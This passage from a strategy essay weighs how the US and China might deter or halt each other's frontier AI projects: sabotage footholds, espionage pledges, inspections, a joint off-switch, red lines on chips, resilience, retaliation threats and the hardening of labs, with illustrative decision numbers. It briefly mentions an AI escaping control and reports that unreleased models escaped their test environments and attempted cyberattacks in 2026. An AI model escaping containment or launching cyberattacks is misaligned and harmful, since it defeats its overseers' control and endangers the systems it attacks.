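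The pledge would also have to cover theft. A commenter on Wildeford's article points out that stealing a model is arguably a maiming attack, because it narrows the gap between the two countries. A government that promised only to spy could copy the rival's best model, taking away the rival's lead, and still have kept its promise on a narrow reading.

### Inspection and a joint off-switch

Hendrycks and Khoja say that minimal forms of MAIM need no treaty, but that more stable forms include verification and enforcement, such as checking the location of chips and using AI to help inspect data centers. An AI inspector could in principle report whether a lab had broken a rule without revealing the lab's research to the other side. Hendrycks and Khoja expect such measures to supplement espionage and sabotage eventually, once the threat of sabotage has given states a reason to accept inspectors.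 Their route to inspection therefore starts with standing access.

A joint off-switch would go further by letting either government halt frontier AI work. Barnett and Scher favor an international version. A switch has large advantages over a foothold because both sides know it exists and can test it, a software update doesn't remove it, and the halted project can resume if the alarm was false.

But because a pause does so little lasting harm, a government might use the switch on very weak evidence. In the earlier decision model, suppose the switch always works, the government loses only 5 units by using it, and there is a 40% chance that the project becomes unstoppable before the government learns the truth. The government should then use the switch once it is 12% sure that the project is decisive. If the switch halted both countries' projects, and the delay to its own project raised the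 government's loss to 30 units, it should wait until it was 52% sure. A country that merely wants to catch up would therefore be much less tempted by a switch that stops everyone. (These numbers are invented, like those in the other examples below.)

The switch would not affect a secret data center, so each side would still want spies. Hackers who broke into the switch could also halt both countries' work at once.

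Politics is the bigger obstacle for now. In *The Narrow Path to a Trump-Xi AI Deal*, Campbell (2026) judges a sweeping agreement to slow AI unlikely but sees a possible opening for narrower cooperation on the most dangerous risks. Jacob Stokes of the Center for a New American Security reports in *Superpowers and AGI* (2026) that the American and Chinese leaders discussed AI in Beijing in May 2026 and told their representatives to set up a channel for further talks. That is a useful start, but still far from letting each country's inspectors into the other's leading labs.

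### Red lines at chips and data centers

Abecassis, writing for MIRI, proposes early red lines at chip production and large data centers to prevent advanced AI development altogether. A government could enforce them without footholds in a rival's labs. Abecassis also suggests that states combine threats with inducements, such as credible assurances that they will share AI's benefits.

Barnett and Scher describe how countries might comply by dismantling data centers and chip factories, as navies scrapped warships under the Washington Naval Treaty of 1922. Rebuilding would take time, so other countries would have longer to respond if one cheated.

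Besides delaying useful AI, such a line may become harder to monitor. *Against racing to AGI* argues that better algorithms and distributed training will eventually make large data centers unnecessary for advancing the frontier. Suppose that states ban clusters of more than 100,000 chips, and that the number needed for the same work halves every year. After three years a developer needs only 12,500, so the ban has to cover much smaller sites, which are easier to hide. States that began by monitoring the ban with satellite photographs could then need footholds in rivals' networks again.

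If a government draws its line early and the threat fails to deter a rival, an attack would also be harder to justify. Attacking a half-built chip factory would start a fight over a danger that might be years away, and few other countries would accept that the government had no choice. But the government would have time for warnings, sanctions and negotiation before it had to decide whether to attack.

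### Preparing to live with a rival's project

Mazarr calls his alternative Resilient Equilibrium. Besides the pledges and the intelligence, he wants the United States to keep investing in AI so that it never falls decisively behind, and to make its society much more resilient. Resilience is the central part of his proposal, and it covers power grids, cybersecurity and disaster recovery as well as AI labs.

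The strategy follows from Mazarr's forecast. He expects superintelligence to emerge through many small steps, at different speeds in different fields, so no single moment would let one country dominate the other. The more likely dangers are separate incidents, such as a terrorist with an engineered pathogen or an AI that escapes control. An attack on a rival's data centers would be a poor remedy for most of them.

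Mazarr accepts that there is too little trust between Washington and Beijing for promises alone to solve the problem. Patell and Guest suggest why promises might still help. Before attacking, a rival would have to believe that AI can give a country a decisive advantage, that the United States is about to get it, and that the United States would use it to destroy the rival's independence. If the rival is 90% sure of each, it thinks the threat is 73% likely to be real. If American restraint reduces its confidence in the last point to 60%, the figure falls to 49%, just below the 50% at which the government in the earlier example would attack if it had an even chance of losing its access. So a promise that the rival only partly believes could still prevent an attack, although it could not reassure a rival that was certain of American hostility.

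Patell and Guest also list more concrete measures, including writing respect for other countries' sovereignty into the specifications that govern how AI models behave. They point out that Hendrycks and Khoja dismiss trust without considering that a state might deliberately build it. This criticism is fair, and the idea has some precedent, since the United States sometimes designed its Cold War nuclear forces for stability rather than to win a war.

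Resilient Equilibrium is weakest if AI progresses quickly. Mazarr's forecast of slow, uneven progress may be right, but the AI Futures Project's November 2026 forecasts allow for a transition of less than a year. Mazarr says his strategy would have shock absorbers even if events came close to a brink. Hardened power grids would help in a crisis, but they would not stop a rival from completing a project it could no longer control.

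Frelinger and Mueller, at RAND, rely less on forecasts. Under their AGI Rideout strategy, the United States would make its AI industry more resilient and develop ways to counter an adversary's new AI-enabled weapons, so that it could avoid disaster whatever course AI took. It would not try to win the race to AGI or to slow it. They expect this strategy to deter conflict without disrupting American progress. It needs no foothold for sabotage, though knowing which weapons to counter would require good intelligence.

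Much of this spending would be worthwhile even if AGI arrived late or proved disappointing. But weapons programs are slow. *Preserving security in a world with powerful AI* (2025) gives the example of the Columbia-class submarines, which will carry American nuclear missiles for most of this century. Construction of the first began in 2020 and should finish in 2031. If AI sped up an adversary's research enough, the adversary could find ways to defeat such systems faster than anyone could modify them. James Fearon's doubts about a disarming strike are a reason to think the worst outcome is less likely, but Rideout still depends on the defender adapting quickly enough.

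### Threats that don't rely on footholds

A government may want the ability to stop a project without deciding in advance to use it. *Superpowers and AGI* recommends that the United States run a scenario exercise to test when and how it might intervene to stop China from developing AGI. It also recommends tracking the resources that go into AGI, and preparing to reverse engineer or steal the technology if China gets it first. This is more limited than a declared policy of striking Chinese labs. Stokes also wants AI talks with China and argues that AGI would not automatically make its owner dominant, because the owner would still have to turn it into wealth, weapons or influence.

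An attacker using missiles needs no foothold, but it does need to know what it is hitting. *Against racing to AGI* describes a hypothetical state that fires on a data center, mistakenly believing that its opponent is training the most advanced AI there, perhaps because the opponent has begun hiding its work. This could lead to nuclear escalation. An inexpensive exercise would not remove this risk, but it could show officials beforehand how little they would know when they had to choose.

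Preparing to steal AGI is partly an alternative to intervening against a rival's project, because a government that expects to copy the technology has less reason to stop the project. But theft requires access, which the rival may cut off, and a successful theft leaves two countries with a system that perhaps neither can control.

Wildeford and Delaney outline a threat of massive retaliation against saboteurs, which suits a country that wants to protect its own project. The United States would also harden its AI projects and make their progress hard for others to judge. Wildeford and Delaney call this risky, but say that it keeps open the possibility of a decisive American victory and isn't obviously riskier than MAIM would be without good coordination over red lines. The commenter on their article calls the retaliation threat "effective hardening" and thinks it plausible but destabilizing.

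A believable threat of this kind would make saboteurs much more patient. If it raised the attacker's losses from an attack in the earlier example from 20 to 50, a government with an even chance of losing its access would wait until it was 91% sure that the project was decisive, instead of 50%. The threat would do much less to restrain a government that expected to be destroyed. If that government would lose 300 instead of 100 to a decisive rival project, it would attack once it was 43% sure, even with the threat in place.

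The threat to retaliate for sabotage is also hard to believe when the sabotage is small, and hard to carry out when nobody knows who was responsible. It does nothing to stop the other side's project. If two countries both relied on it, they would race in secret, each unable to see how close the other was to superintelligence.

Economic pressure is the least violent of these threats. In September 2026 the leaders of Anthropic, OpenAI and xAI called for slower AI development, after unreleased models had escaped their test environments and attempted cyberattacks. *How to Make an AI Deal With China* (Salib and Goldstein, 2026) argues that China will not accept a deal that leaves it permanently in second place, and that the United States should therefore be ready to threaten "throttling" to get a deal under which both countries slow down. The most obvious way for the United States to throttle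 would be to tighten limits on chips and computing power.

Washington may not carry out the threat. According to Just Security's *U.S.-China Competition Accelerates Across the Tech Stack* (2026), the Trump administration was avoiding new export controls or sanctions over Chinese cyberespionage at the end of 2025 because it feared upsetting a trade truce. If it would not impose these penalties for actual intrusions, China may not believe a threat over a future research project. Rhodium Group's *Recursive Self-Denial*, published on December 2, 2026, describes American policy as still caught between bargaining with China and strictly enforcing controls, and expects a policy somewhere between the two.

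The record on whether economic pressure leads to war is more encouraging. During 2025 the United States and China rapidly imposed trade and technology restrictions on each other, then negotiated to roll them back. The dispute cost both countries money but did not lead to war. However, economic pressure works slowly, and a rival that sees it coming can stockpile chips, so the pressure has to start long before an intelligence recursion does.

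### The dispute over hardening

These strategies differ most over whether states should protect their AI projects from attack. Mazarr wants states to harden, disperse and conceal them, so that nobody thinks a first strike would succeed. Hendrycks and Khoja think drastic hardening, combined with a refusal to negotiate, would confirm that a state has belligerent intentions.

Each side draws on a different part of Cold War history. The 1972 Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty reflected the fear that a country able to protect its cities might strike first and survive a weakened reply. But the superpowers also spent heavily on concrete silos and submarines, which protected their ability to retaliate and so gave the other side less reason to strike. The treaty let each country defend a few sites, and the United States used this to protect missile silos in North Dakota.

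An AI lab resembles a factory for a weapon that doesn't exist yet more than it resembles a city or a missile silo. Protecting a lab therefore doesn't preserve the existing balance the way protecting a silo does, and how much it alarms a rival depends on what the rival expects the lab to build.

How strongly protection suggests aggression also depends on the kind of protection. Labs have to keep out criminals and terrorists in any case, so suppose that 95% of aggressive states and 80% of peaceful ones would tighten their labs' computer security. A rival that saw a state do so should raise its estimate of the chance that the state is aggressive from 20% to only 23%. But if 40% of aggressive states and 5% of peaceful ones would build a secret underground data center, discovering one should raise the estimate from 20% to 67%. Hendrycks and Khoja's inference from protection to aggression is therefore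 reasonable for a secret data center but very weak for tighter computer security.

Mazarr recommends concealment as well as reassurance, but if both countries hid their data centers, neither would know enough about the other's progress for his strategy to work. A well-protected lab that admitted inspectors would be safer than a hidden one, since the rival could see what it was doing without being able to wreck it.

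The choice also depends on timing. In the earlier example, sabotage works 60% of the time, and the government loses 20 units by using it but would lose 100 to a decisive rival project. Before the lab starts hardening, the government has a 10% chance of losing its access before it learns the truth about the project. That chance is 90% while the lab is closing its weaknesses. Afterward, sabotage works only 15% of the time and isn't worth trying. Some governments would never go beyond a cyberattack, but others fear the project enough to fire missiles, which in this example work 90% of the time and leave the attacker 60 units worse off.

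| What the rival is willing to do | Before hardening | While the lab is hardening | After hackers can't get in |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cyberattacks only | Attacks once 83% sure | Attacks once 36% sure | Doesn't attack |
| Cyberattacks or missiles | Attacks once 95% sure | Attacks once 69% sure | Fires missiles once certain |

Mazarr's argument works well for a rival in the top row. Such a rival hurries because it may lose its access, so it has no reason to hurry once the access is gone. The danger lasts only while the rival can see the lab hardening its systems and still has a way in. The lab can shorten that period by working quickly and without notice. It can also start early, while the rival still doubts that the project is decisive. A rival that is only 10% sure of this will not attack at any stage, even if it knows it is about to be shut out.

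Hendrycks and Khoja's warning fits the bottom row better, because that rival fears the project itself. Keeping the rival's hackers out leaves it just as frightened and takes away its least destructive option. It would still have a reason to attack unless the lab were also safe from missiles. If dispersal and thick concrete reduced a missile strike's chance of success below 60%, a strike would no longer be worth launching. But construction on that scale takes years and is hard to hide. If the rival saw that it was losing both options at once, it would again attack once it was 36% sure.

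Hardening a project is most dangerous late, when the project already looks threatening and a rival can watch the work being done. Early computer security is much safer, and MAIM's proponents have little reason to object to it except that it would weaken the threat of sabotage they rely on. Late hardening could still be worthwhile if it came with inspections, because the rival would then have another way to learn whether it needed to attack.

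The end of the Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty offers some reassurance. When the United States withdrew in 2002 to build missile defenses, Russia did not attack. It responded over the following years with new weapons that it said could evade them. But the American defenses were far too small to stop a full Russian strike, so Russia could safely wait. A country that expected its rival to have superintelligence within a year might think waiting was too dangerous.

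### The postures compared

The table scores each posture on five tests. The scores are judgments and assume that governments carry out each strategy reasonably well. Only standing access could stop a recursion at short notice without missiles or the rival's consent, so it remains attractive despite its poor scores on the other tests.

| Posture | Works without secret access? | Can a state announce it? | How would a rival read it on discovery? | Does it reward acting first? | What does failure cost? |
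|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standing access for sabotage | No | The threat, but not the means | As preparation for attack | Yes, when access is at risk | A crisis, and the project may continue |
| Espionage only | No | The pledge, but not the footholds | Possibly as preparation for attack | No, if the pledge holds | Warning without a way to act |
| Inspection and a joint off-switch | Mostly, once in place | Yes | Little to discover | Little, if it halts both sides | A secret project goes unchecked |
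| Red lines at chips and data centers | Yes, while projects need large sites | Yes | Little to discover | Some, before a site is finished | A war over a distant danger |
| Resilient Equilibrium | Partly, as it needs good intelligence | Yes, except the spying | Spying undermines the pledges | Mainly while hardening is under way | A fast project succeeds unopposed |
| AGI Rideout | Mostly | Yes | As defense, unless labs are hidden | Mainly while hardening is under way | Countermeasures arrive too late |
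| Readiness to intervene | Yes for missiles, no for theft | In part | As a war plan | Yes, as the project nears success | War, perhaps over a harmless project |
| Massive retaliation | Yes | It has to be public | Hidden labs look like a bid for dominance | Less, if rivals believe it | A catastrophic war or an exposed bluff |
| Economic pressure | Yes | Yes | Little to discover | Some, as the target stockpiles chips | Lost trade, and the project continues |
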